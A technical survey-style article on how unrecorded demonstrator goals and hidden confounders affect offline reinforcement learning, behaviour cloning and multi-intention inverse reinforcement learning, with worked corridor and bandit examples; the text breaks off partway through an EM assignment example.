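# Robustness of offline reinforcement learning to hidden intentions

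## Offline reinforcement learning and hidden intentions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. Usually the program learns by acting, observing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns a rule for acting from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, such as hospital treatment histories or logs of people steering a robot arm, without trying any actions of its own during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example of where this restriction makes sense, because nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients, but records of what physicians did already exist.

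*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (Zheng, Park and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that large datasets often pool many users doing different tasks, with no label for what each user was trying to do. An *intention*, written $z$, is the goal a demonstrator was pursuing. *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine, 2023) defines it formally as a reward function $r_z$ that the demonstrator acts to maximise. An intention is hidden when the dataset does not record it. Whether hidden intentions harm the learned policy depends on the learning method and on what else $z$ influences.

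### States, actions and values

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Only some hidden variables break this assumption.

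A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the learner looks for a policy with the highest expected return. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-function satisfies

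$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Q-learning applies this equation repeatedly to recorded transitions. For each transition $(s,a,r,s')$, it computes the right-hand side with its current estimates and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the result. The equation has no term for who chose the action $a$ or why.

The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset. The simplest way to use the dataset is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the observed state and ignores rewards. Even when all demonstrators share one goal, the clone's errors can compound. Levine and colleagues describe a known bound: if the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps can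 grow as $H^2\epsilon$. This is because one mistake can carry the clone into unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. If an expert could label the states the clone visits, the growth would be only $H\epsilon$. With $H = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constants, the expected number of mistakes would be 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The bound also assumes that each state has one correct action to copy, but there may be several when demonstrators have different hidden goals.

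### Actions that nobody took

Q-learning can in principle improve on the demonstrators, but offline it can overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data. The maximum in the equation runs over all actions, including those that nobody took in state $s'$. A neural network estimates values for these too, and some of the estimates are too high. The maximum selects the overestimates, and the update passes them back to earlier states. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try the action.

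Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error*. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on a simulated hopping robot using three kinds of data: a million steps of deliberately noisy experience, the experience of a second agent that was training at the same time, and a million transitions from an expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data, even when both agents learned from identical transitions with the same algorithm. On the expert's data, it overestimated the value of actions the expert never took and soon began choosing them, and its value estimates diverged. A bigger dataset does not reliably help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the return rises and then collapses as training continues, even with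 larger datasets.

One widely used remedy never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum by an *expectile*, an asymmetric kind of average. The expectile of a random quantity $x$ with parameter $\tau$ is the number $m$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(x < m)|\,(x-m)^2\,\right],$$

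where $\mathbf{1}(x<m)$ equals 1 if $x$ lies below $m$ and 0 otherwise. Values above $m$ get weight $\tau$ and values below it get weight $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the two weights agree and $m$ is the ordinary mean. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $m$ approaches the maximum.

Suppose a state has four recorded actions with values 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.25. For $\tau = 0.9$, the weighted errors above and below the estimate $m$ balance when $0.9(1-m) = 3 \times 0.1\,m$, which gives $m = 0.75$. This estimate is most of the way from the mean to the best recorded value, and it uses no values for unrecorded actions. The size of the shift depends on how common the best action is. If that action made up only one record in a hundred, the same $\tau$ would give about 0.08.

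The full method, implicit Q-learning, alternates between two fits. It sets $V(s)$ to an upper expectile of $Q(s,a)$ over the recorded actions, then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$ with squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues keep the fits separate because an expectile taken over whole outcomes would also favour actions that reached a good next state only by luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau = 0.7$ as a balance between using the best observed actions and guarding against noise; in the four-action example it gives 0.44. The best $\tau$ varies with the task and the dataset, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) still lists tuning it without any trials as a key difficulty.

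### A corridor with two exits

A small example separates the effect of hidden goals from these other problems. People walk down a corridor to a junction, where 60% turn left and 40% turn right, and each reaches the exit they wanted. The dataset records their positions and turns, but not which exit they wanted. A new task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand exit and 0 for the left-hand one.

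Behaviour cloning reproduces the proportions in the data, so it turns right 40% of the time and fails on the other 60%. More records would only make it match the 60/40 split more exactly. Q-learning first relabels each old transition with the new reward. Only right turns lead to the rewarded exit, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the exits one step beyond the junction, $Q$ is 0.9 for right and 0 for left, and the learned policy always turns right. The 60/40 split affects only the number of samples behind each estimate.

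Hidden goals alone, then, do not bias value learning if the state records everything that affects outcomes, the data cover every action, and the new reward is known. Fujimoto and colleagues state the classical result that Q-learning with a table of values converges to the optimum, whoever generated the data, if every possible transition has some chance of being sampled and the updates continue forever. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, state that if no unrecorded variable influences both actions and outcomes, the recorded frequencies $P(s' \mid s,a)$ are the true transition probabilities, and the same holds for recorded rewards.

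The coverage proviso matters because if every recorded walker had wanted the left exit, the value of turning right would be pure extrapolation. Hidden goals therefore have an indirect effect even in the benign case, because they influence which actions the dataset contains. Some methods do not need data on every action. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, distinguish guarantees that require the data to cover all candidate policies from guarantees that require them to cover only one good policy. The corridor is also small enough to store its values in a table. In large state spaces, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021), good coverage and a model able to represent the correct value function do not together guarantee learning from a reasonable number of samples, so a method can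 be unbiased and still need too much data.

The proviso about rewards is easier to overlook. Suppose the records include a satisfaction score, which is 1 when a walker reaches the exit they wanted. Every recorded turn then scores 1, so a learner that uses the score as its reward will rate both turns as perfect. But turning left would satisfy only 60% of new visitors from the same population. The walker's goal determined both the turn and the score, so a turn's average score doesn't measure how well that turn would serve someone else. Relabelling the data with a known reward function removes the problem, and *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this method to learn many tasks from a single dataset. Many relabelling schemes need the reward function's formula, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement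 Learning* (2024) notes, so there are fewer options when the function is unknown. A crude substitute can still be useful. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a learner can benefit from other tasks' data when all of it is simply given a reward of zero, or the lowest possible reward.

### Where a policy goes and what it finds there

Relabelling suggests splitting a value into two parts: where a policy goes, and what those places pay. The *occupancy measure* captures the first. It is the discounted distribution of future states $s_f$ reached from a given state and action under a given policy:

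$$p^\pi_\gamma(s_f \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s_f \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a, \pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the reward depends only on the state, multiplying by $r(s_f)$ and summing over states gives the expected return times $1-\gamma$. Hence the identity that Zheng and colleagues build on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_f \sim p^\pi_\gamma(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[r(s_f)\right].$$

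In the corridor, turning right puts a mass of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ on the right exit. Dividing by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ recovers the value of 0.9. A learner that has the occupancy measure can compute the value under any new reward this way without revisiting the transitions.

The identity holds for one policy at a time, so a mixture of intentions does matter here. If a walker one step before the junction follows the recorded mixture from there on, it reaches the right exit 40% of the time, and walking on is worth $0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.324$. Under a policy that will turn right, walking on is worth 0.81. The first figure is correct for a walker picked at random but is no guide to what is achievable. An expectile closes most of the gap. At the junction, the recorded actions have a mean value of 0.36 and a maximum of 0.9, and the expectile with $\tau = 0.9$ is about 0.77. Another solution is to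 make the prediction depend on the intention. Ghosh and colleagues define a function $V(s, s_+, z)$ that measures how much an agent in state $s$, acting on intention $z$, can expect to visit a later state $s_+$. Multiplying it by the reward at each $s_+$ and summing gives each intention's expected return for any reward.

### When the hidden variable does more

Goals are one kind of unrecorded variable among many. A *contextual Markov decision process* allows for the rest: at the start of each episode nature fixes a context $c$, which the learner does not see, and the context may change the rewards, the dynamics or the demonstrator's choices. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the model as a set of MDPs that share their states and actions, with one MDP for each context. Their examples include diabetic patients whose blood sugar behaves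 differently by age and gender. They keep the context out of the state because it never changes within an episode, so adding it would only split the state space into disconnected copies. (The similarly named "contextual decision process", which *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) introduced, is a different model: there the agent observes a context at every step.)

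Authors make different assumptions about how long the context stays fixed. In *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) hold it constant over a run of episodes. For example, a teacher may know a pupil's learning style, which the dataset omits. They explain the assumption with two slot machines, only one of which pays. If the paying machine changes at random before every pull, each choice is wrong half the time and earlier pulls don't help the player choose. Zheng and colleagues assume only that consecutive transitions share an intention.

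What matters most for an offline learner is which parts of the process the context touches.

Suppose $c$ determines only what the demonstrator wants, as in the corridor as first described. The transition probabilities are then the same in every context, and $c$ affects the data only through the choice of action. Pooling the records harms cloning but not Q-learning, and a clone that also reads its own earlier actions can come to rely on them.

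Suppose a hidden factor affects the dynamics. For example, the floor is icy on some days, and walkers neither know this in advance nor adapt to it. The pooled transition frequencies average over icy and dry days, and may not match those on any actual day. The Markov property also fails, because a slip two steps ago is evidence about the next step. A policy that uses the outcomes of its last few steps can therefore do better than any policy that uses only the current position.

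**Hidden information can affect both the action and its outcome.** Suppose instead that only one exit is unlocked each day, the right one on 40% of days, and that the regulars know which one and turn towards it. The dataset has the same statistics as the original: 60% of turns are left, 40% are right, and everyone gets out by the exit they turned to. Q-learning again values a right turn at 0.9, but a policy that always turns right would get out on only 40% of days, for a value of 0.36. The learner can't distinguish the two corridors from the records alone, so it needs to know something about how the records arose.

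The locked door is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded variable that influences both the demonstrator's action and its outcome. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give a medical example. A doctor chooses a treatment partly from signs of severity that are never recorded. Severity also affects recovery, so the recorded link between treatment and recovery partly reflects the doctor's unrecorded judgement. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) applies the notation of causal inference to this setting. In that notation, the data supply $p(y \mid x,a)$, the chance of outcome $y$ among cases with features $x$ where someone chose action $a$. The learner needs $p(y \mid x, do(a))$, the chance if a policy imposes $a$ regardless. For the right-hand door, these are 1 and 0.4. Juliani and colleagues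 stress that confounding is separate from coverage. A method that is cautious about unrecorded actions does not protect against confounding, and in general no sample size makes up for the missing variable.

### What robustness can mean

"Robust to hidden intentions" can refer to at least three properties, and a policy may have one without the others. In the original corridor, both doors are open, and a new visitor arrives whose preferred exit the policy does not know. The policy scores 1 if it delivers the visitor to that exit.

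Good *average* performance means a high expected score over the distribution of intentions. Balazadeh and colleagues use a criterion of this type, measuring regret (the shortfall from a policy that knows the context) averaged over contexts. Always turning left is best by this criterion, with a score of 0.6. Good *worst-case* performance means a high score for whichever intention the policy serves least well. Always turning left scores 0 for a visitor who wants the right exit, while a coin flip guarantees 0.5 to everyone but has a lower average. The behaviour clone falls between them, with an average of 0.52 and a worst case of 0.4.

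Hallak and colleagues suggest that optimizing for the worst case is reasonable when episodes are too short to reveal the context, but they add that this is hard to compute. Efficient methods exist if the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. But a context determines all the transitions together, so this independence doesn't hold, and the general problem is intractable.

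A policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ that receives the goal $z$ as an input, commonly as a vector of numbers, is *stable* if a small accidental or adversarial disturbance of $z$ causes only a small loss of return. A policy that turns right for positive numbers and left for negative ones takes both kinds of visitor to the correct door when the number is accurate, but a slight error near zero can send someone to the wrong door. A policy that always turns left is perfectly stable because it ignores the goal, so a stability figure is of little use without the return on undisturbed goals.

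## How mixed goals mislead imitation and behaviour-constrained learning

In the corridor, a clone of the walkers always turned towards a real exit, though often the wrong one. Cloning can do worse when actions are continuous. Suppose drivers approach an obstacle in the middle of the road, and half steer left, to $-1$, and half steer right, to $+1$. A least-squares clone predicts the mean, 0, and drives into the obstacle. Fitting a single Gaussian distribution doesn't help. The best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density peaks at 0, and 38% of its probability lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, where nobody steered.

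This failure is called *mode averaging*, where a mode is a cluster of similar actions. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a policy cloned by regression on four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. It followed the average route and never succeeded on any task. It also failed every time on a surgical robot whose demonstrators had grasped tissue in two different ways.

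Averaging does harm only in states where the recorded actions split into distinct groups, or modes, and common benchmarks have few such states. Datres and colleagues estimated an average of 1.0 to 1.2 modes per state in five standard simulated robot datasets, where regression remained competitive. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with generative policies, which learn a distribution over actions and sample from it. Across 28 benchmarks, with the same network architectures for both, the generative policies had a clear advantage on only a few tasks, which required high precision. Replacing their sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered success only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 at pushing a block and from 0.80 to 0.76 at hanging up a tool. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can cope with mixed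 goals.

### Staying close to a policy nobody followed

Offline reinforcement learning also has rewards to go on, so it might seem safe from averaging. But many offline methods avoid extrapolation error by keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, which they first have to estimate. Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Behavior Estimation from Multi-Source Data for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain what goes wrong in one of them, BRAC-v. It subtracts from the policy's value a multiple of the penalty

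$$D(\pi, b) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log b(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $b$ is the estimated behaviour policy. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree. In the driving example, $b$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A Gaussian policy with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ then pays

$$D = -\log \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + m^2 - 1\right).$$

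For any given spread, the penalty is 0.5 higher for steering to $-1$ or $+1$ than for steering at the obstacle. The penalty, which is meant to keep the policy within the data, therefore pushes it outside the data in this case.

Other methods apply the constraint without estimating $b$. They copy the recorded actions but weight each one by $\exp(A(s,a)/\lambda)$, where $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the *advantage* of the action and a smaller $\lambda$ favours good actions more strongly. If both routes serve the new task equally well, the weights are equal and a Gaussian policy still centres on 0. If the advantage is $+1$ for right and $-1$ for left, then with $\lambda = 1$ the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, and the mean moves to 0.76. Rewards therefore reduce averaging only to the extent that they favour one mode. Implicit Q-learning also obtains its policy by weighted copying, so a Gaussian policy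 can steer between the routes even when the values are correct.

In *Latent-Variable Advantage-Weighted Policy Optimization for Offline RL*, Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2022) trained AWAC, a weighted-copying method, on data from a simulated navigation task in which some trajectories passed an obstacle on one side and some on the other. Most of the actions AWAC then sampled were outside the data and led to a collision.

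Zhang and Kashima measured how much mixing data sources reduces performance. For each of three simulated locomotion tasks, they trained five agents and built five datasets of a million transitions each, the first from one agent and the last from all five. With five sources, BRAC-v lost about half of the performance it had with one. Averaging may not explain the whole loss, because CQL, which does not estimate the behaviour policy, also got worse. The five agents shared a task, so the experiment tests the effect of mixed habits more directly than that of mixed goals.

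### Early remedies and their limits

The early remedies gave the policy an extra input, a *latent variable*, which could stand for "the left-hand way" or "the right-hand way". In LAPO, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, an encoder assigns a code $u$ to each recorded action, and an action policy $\pi(a \mid s,u)$ learns to reproduce the action from the code, with more weight on high-advantage actions. A second policy then picks the code with the highest estimated value within a bounded range. The bound is needed because unfamiliar codes produce unfamiliar actions, and removing it made the results much worse.

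LAPO had the best score on 9 of 12 tasks with mixed data, and its average was 49% higher than the next-best method's. On data from narrower sources, the gain was 8%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, LAPO scored 201 in the largest maze, compared with 64 for the runner-up, but only 74 at making a simulated walker run forward, compared with 103 for CQL. A mixture of Gaussians, a more obvious way to represent several modes, gave inconsistent results. It raised AWAC's score from $-8$ to 71 at running backward, but lowered it from 72 to 0 in the smallest maze for a four-legged robot.

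Zhang and Kashima's remedy sorts whole trajectories into $K$ groups and estimates one behaviour policy per group. The penalty then compares the learned policy with the policy estimated for each trajectory's group. On one simulated hopping robot dataset that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, this raised BRAC-v's score from 0.8 to 98. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because they tried five values of $K$ and reported the best for each dataset, which someone with no access to the environment could not do. The method also assumes that each trajectory follows a single policy throughout.

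Later work explains why a latent variable can fail to keep the modes apart. Datres and colleagues proved that a code which distinguishes $K$ equally common modes must carry at least $\log K$ units of information about the action, or one bit for two routes. But training usually penalises codes that stray from the distribution used at deployment, which limits their information to at most a constant divided by the penalty's weight. A heavy penalty therefore merges the modes. Diffusion and flow policies, which turn random noise into actions, have a different limit. Their smooth transformation can't jump between distant modes, so some of the noise becomes actions that lie between them. On the two tasks with 16 routes, generative policies covered nearly every route but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time.

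A policy that covers all the modes must still choose which one to follow. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a diffusion-based behaviour-cloning policy for driving could express conflicting left and right decisions, but was inconsistent in complex urban navigation without a given route. A policy that samples again at every step can start left and then swerve right. Predicting several actions at once helps, as does giving the policy its own past actions as input, but using past actions introduces a second failure.

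### Mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

Clones that read the history often just repeat their last action. Researchers have seen this with steering, braking and acceleration in driving. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call it the *latching effect* and trace it to a faulty inference. In their model, the expert knows the context $c$, but the learner sees only the history $h_t = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t)$. It can estimate how probable each context is and mix the expert's policies accordingly:

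$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_c p(c \mid h_t)\, \pi^E(a \mid c, s_t).$$

There are two candidates for $p(c \mid h_t)$, the posterior over contexts:

$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi^E(a_i \mid c, s_i)\, p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c),$$

$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

The first posterior counts past actions as evidence about the context $c$. That is correct for the demonstrations, because the expert knew $c$ when choosing its actions. Once the learner is acting, its own past actions provide no information about $c$ beyond what it had already observed. The second posterior therefore treats them as interventions, in the sense of $do(a)$, and uses only their consequences. Cloning from histories leads to the first posterior because that posterior is correct for every training example, so extra data do not correct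 the learner's error.

The two posteriors differ in the *causal bandit*, a problem from *Shaking the foundations* (2021). One of five arms is chosen at random to be correct for the whole episode. Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. Each pull produces positive or negative feedback, which is wrong with probability 0.4. A new learner with no information pulls arm 3 and receives negative feedback.

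| | If arm 3 is correct | If a given other arm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the expert pulls arm 3 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| Probability of negative feedback | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.015 |

The first posterior uses the products and gives arm 3 a probability of $0.36/(0.36 + 4 \times 0.015) = 0.857$. The second uses only the feedback row and gives $0.4/(0.4 + 4 \times 0.6) = 0.143$. Both started from 0.2, so the negative feedback has made the first learner much more confident in arm 3. It pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.78, compared with 0.15 for the second learner. Each further pull of arm 3 with negative feedback multiplies the first learner's odds for arm 3 over any other arm by 24.

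The same arithmetic may explain why small changes in the problem can matter so much. The expert is 36 times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is correct as when another given arm is. One negative response can outweigh the evidence from that pull only if feedback is wrong less than 1 time in 37. If the expert errs half the time, the ratio drops to 4 and the threshold rises to 1 in 5, so a less accurate expert is safer to copy in this respect.

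Swamy and colleagues varied both error rates and ran each learner for 2,000 steps, averaging over 100 trials. The learner with the second posterior matched the expert except when feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The learner with the first posterior showed sharp phase transitions, where a slight change in either error rate could switch it from matching the expert to latching. When it latched, it kept pulling its first arm despite the feedback and was right in 1 episode in 5, the same as chance. It matched the expert over a wider range of feedback error rates when the expert erred more often.

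The continuous-control experiments used two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed, which only the expert knew at the start. The first robot, a two-legged "half-cheetah", could observe only whether it was above or below the target. The second, a four-legged "ant", learned the target after 200 steps. The clones were trained on 25 demonstrations, and some also received the last five states and four actions. Adding this history lowered the clones' returns on both robots, but it did not cause a sharp decline under DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the states the learner visits. The drop from adding history is more informative than DAgger's overall lead, which could also come from correcting ordinary compounding errors.

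Latching can be harmless. *Shaking the foundations* notes that conditioning on past actions does no harm when there is no hidden confounder. If walkers' goals affect only their own choices, a clone that remembers starting towards the left and keeps going that way is behaving like a randomly chosen walker. Latching does harm when the current episode has its own correct answer and the observations give evidence of it, as with the bandit's correct arm or a new visitor who objects.

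### Is interaction necessary?

Swamy and colleagues claim that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent latching. Their theorems support sufficiency, provided that the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable. For interactive methods, the long-run gap in average reward depends only on the errors that persist. For cloning, the bound adds up all the errors, including early ones. To show that this bound can be tight, they use a learner that walks off a cliff at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. Its error rate shrinks to zero, yet it is certain to fall eventually. The example proves that a small error on expert data does not guarantee good performance, but it involves no hidden context and does not prove that every method restricted to a fixed dataset must fail.

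Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, proved that recorded demonstrations can be enough. Their theorem assumes infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, a context that stays fixed within each one, and an expert who tries every action in every state infinitely often. Under these assumptions, the learner can infer from each demonstration both the dynamics of its context and the expert's policy there. At deployment, the learner weights each demonstration by how well its dynamics predict the results of the learner's own actions, ignoring how likely the expert was to choose those actions. This recovers the second posterior. The causal bandit meets the coverage condition whenever the expert sometimes errs. In 2,000 pulls, the expert above would try the correct arm about 1,800 times and each other arm about 50 times, enough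 to estimate the feedback rates roughly.

The necessity claim is therefore false in general, but disproving it requires strong assumptions. An expert who never errs provides no data on the other arms, and the theorem does not bound the number of demonstrations needed. Vuorio and colleagues' practical method lets the learner explore the environment but not query the expert. It matched DAgger on two of three control tasks and came close on the third. An ordinary behaviour-cloned policy with memory did much worse even with unlimited fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data was not the cause.

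### Remedies that use only recorded data

Other work tries to stop the copying directly. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposes that the problem arises only when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the history makes the previous action easy to recover. It trains the policy against an adversary so that the policy ignores the previous action. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) trains the policy's memory to predict the change in action instead of the action. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two options for driving: hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples, and penalising the policy for relying on leaked information about past actions.

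These methods hide past actions, so they do not compute the second posterior, which still depends on those actions. A learner cannot use negative feedback without a record of which arm it pulled. Hiding actions makes more sense when the rest of the observation is enough to determine what to do.

Policies can also misuse history by relying too little on past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that modern diffusion policies depend on their past actions less than experts do, and addresses this by training them to predict both past and future actions. *BPP* (2026) found that this remedy works only under certain task conditions, and reports that adding history still often hurts robot imitation.

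Causal analysis can sometimes show in advance whether cloning will work. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers drone footage of a motorway in which the tail lights of the car in front are not visible. The filmed driver responds to those lights, which also affect which response is good. In a simple version of this problem, the driver always succeeds, but a perfect clone of the recorded behaviour succeeds half the time, as would any policy that sees only the footage. If the tail lights influenced only the driver's choice, cloning would succeed. The paper proves that, given a known causal graph and no further information about the data, imitation is possible exactly when some set of variables available to the learner blocks every connection between the action and the reward other than the action's own effect. *Scalable Causal Imitation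 Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends this approach to long tasks, on which its methods sometimes surpassed the expert.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use a fixed dataset and replace the criterion with assumptions about noise. They separate hidden information $w_t$ that the expert sees from noise $n_t$ that nobody sees, and assume that recorded actions follow

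$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, w_t) + n_t.$$

In their airline example, $w_t$ is the expert's knowledge of seasonal demand, and $n_t$ is a fluctuation in operating costs that affects ticket prices. The noise influences both states and actions, which biases an ordinary clone. The authors assume that noise $k$ or more steps apart is independent. The history up to $k$ steps ago can then serve as an *instrument*, something that helps predict the recent history but is unrelated to the current noise. They look for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

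$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0.$$

With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, the DML-IL method came closest to the expert at ticket pricing, while behaviour cloning, with or without history, did little better than a random policy. DML-IL also did best on three simulated robots. Its advantage shrank as $k$ grew, and at $k = 20$ in the pricing task it was close to a method that ignores $w_t$.

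For an episode of $T$ steps, the theory bounds the total loss relative to the expert by $T^2(\kappa\varepsilon\nu + 2\delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fitting error, $\nu$ grows as the instrument weakens, and $\kappa$ depends on the noise. The term $\delta$ measures what cannot be inferred about $w_t$ from the history, and more data do not remove it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed $T$, so with $T = 500$ the bound is uninformative once $\delta$ reaches 0.001.

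DML-IL also has a different target from the second posterior: the expert's average action given a history that the expert produced. In the causal bandit, which has no $n_t$, this target is the same policy that latches. DML-IL removes the bias from noise, but does not by itself stop a learner from treating its own actions as the expert's.

The user must also supply $k$, or an upper limit on it, and generally cannot confirm that value from the data. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, propose a test for finding a valid instrument, and one of their two learning methods is fully offline. Shao and colleagues warn that their approach does not suit every problem, particularly in healthcare, where hidden influences on the action are rarely additive. Without the additive assumption, a learner can at best bound the effect.

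## Recovering separate goals from unlabelled demonstrations

Grouping trajectories, as Zhang and Kashima did, separates different behaviours but does not identify the goal behind each one. Knowing the goal is more useful because a learner can pursue it in states that no demonstrator visited.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that explains the trajectories of a demonstrator who acted well, or nearly so. Most methods assume that a single reward function explains the whole dataset. In *multi-intention* IRL, the dataset reflects several reward functions, and no labels show which one explains which trajectory. Fitting the rewards therefore requires knowing how to group the trajectories, which in turn requires knowing the rewards.

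### Alternating between groups and rewards

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, break the circle with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models when some labels are missing. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where the features $\phi$ might be speed and collisions. Any choice of weights $\theta$ implies Q-values, which the method computes with a softened version of the maximum. The Q-values in turn imply a policy that favours better actions without always choosing the best one:

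$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q_\theta(s,a'))}.$$

The constant $\beta$ expresses how reliably demonstrators choose good actions, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fix it at 0.5. The user chooses a number of clusters $K$. The method gives each cluster $j$ random reward weights $\theta_j$ and a random share $\rho_j$ of the data, then repeats two steps.

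**Assign.** For each trajectory $\xi_i$, compute the probability that it belongs to each cluster:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi_i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s)}{\sum_{l} \rho_l \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi_i} \pi_{\theta_l}(a \mid s)}.$$

**Refit.** Set each share $\rho_j$ to the average of $z_{ij}$ over all trajectories. Then adjust $\theta_j$ to maximise

$$\sum_i z_{ij} \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi_i} \log \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s).$$

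The assignment formula leaves out the transition probabilities because they are the same for every goal and cancel. They would not cancel if the hidden variable also changed the dynamics. The method still needs the transition probabilities to compute the Q-values.

### One assignment by hand

Suppose the walkers from the corridor now cross a wide hall tile by tile, stepping left or right, to reach the left or right exit. The current shares are 0.6 for the left-exit goal and 0.4 for the right-exit goal. For simplicity, assume that at every tile a walker steps towards the preferred exit with probability 0.8. With $\beta = 0.5$, this corresponds to a gap of about 2.8 between the Q-values of the two steps. One recorded trajectory is right, right, left.

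| | Right-exit goal | Left-exit goal |
|---|---|---|
| Current share | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the three steps | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 |
| Product | 0.0512 | 0.0192 |
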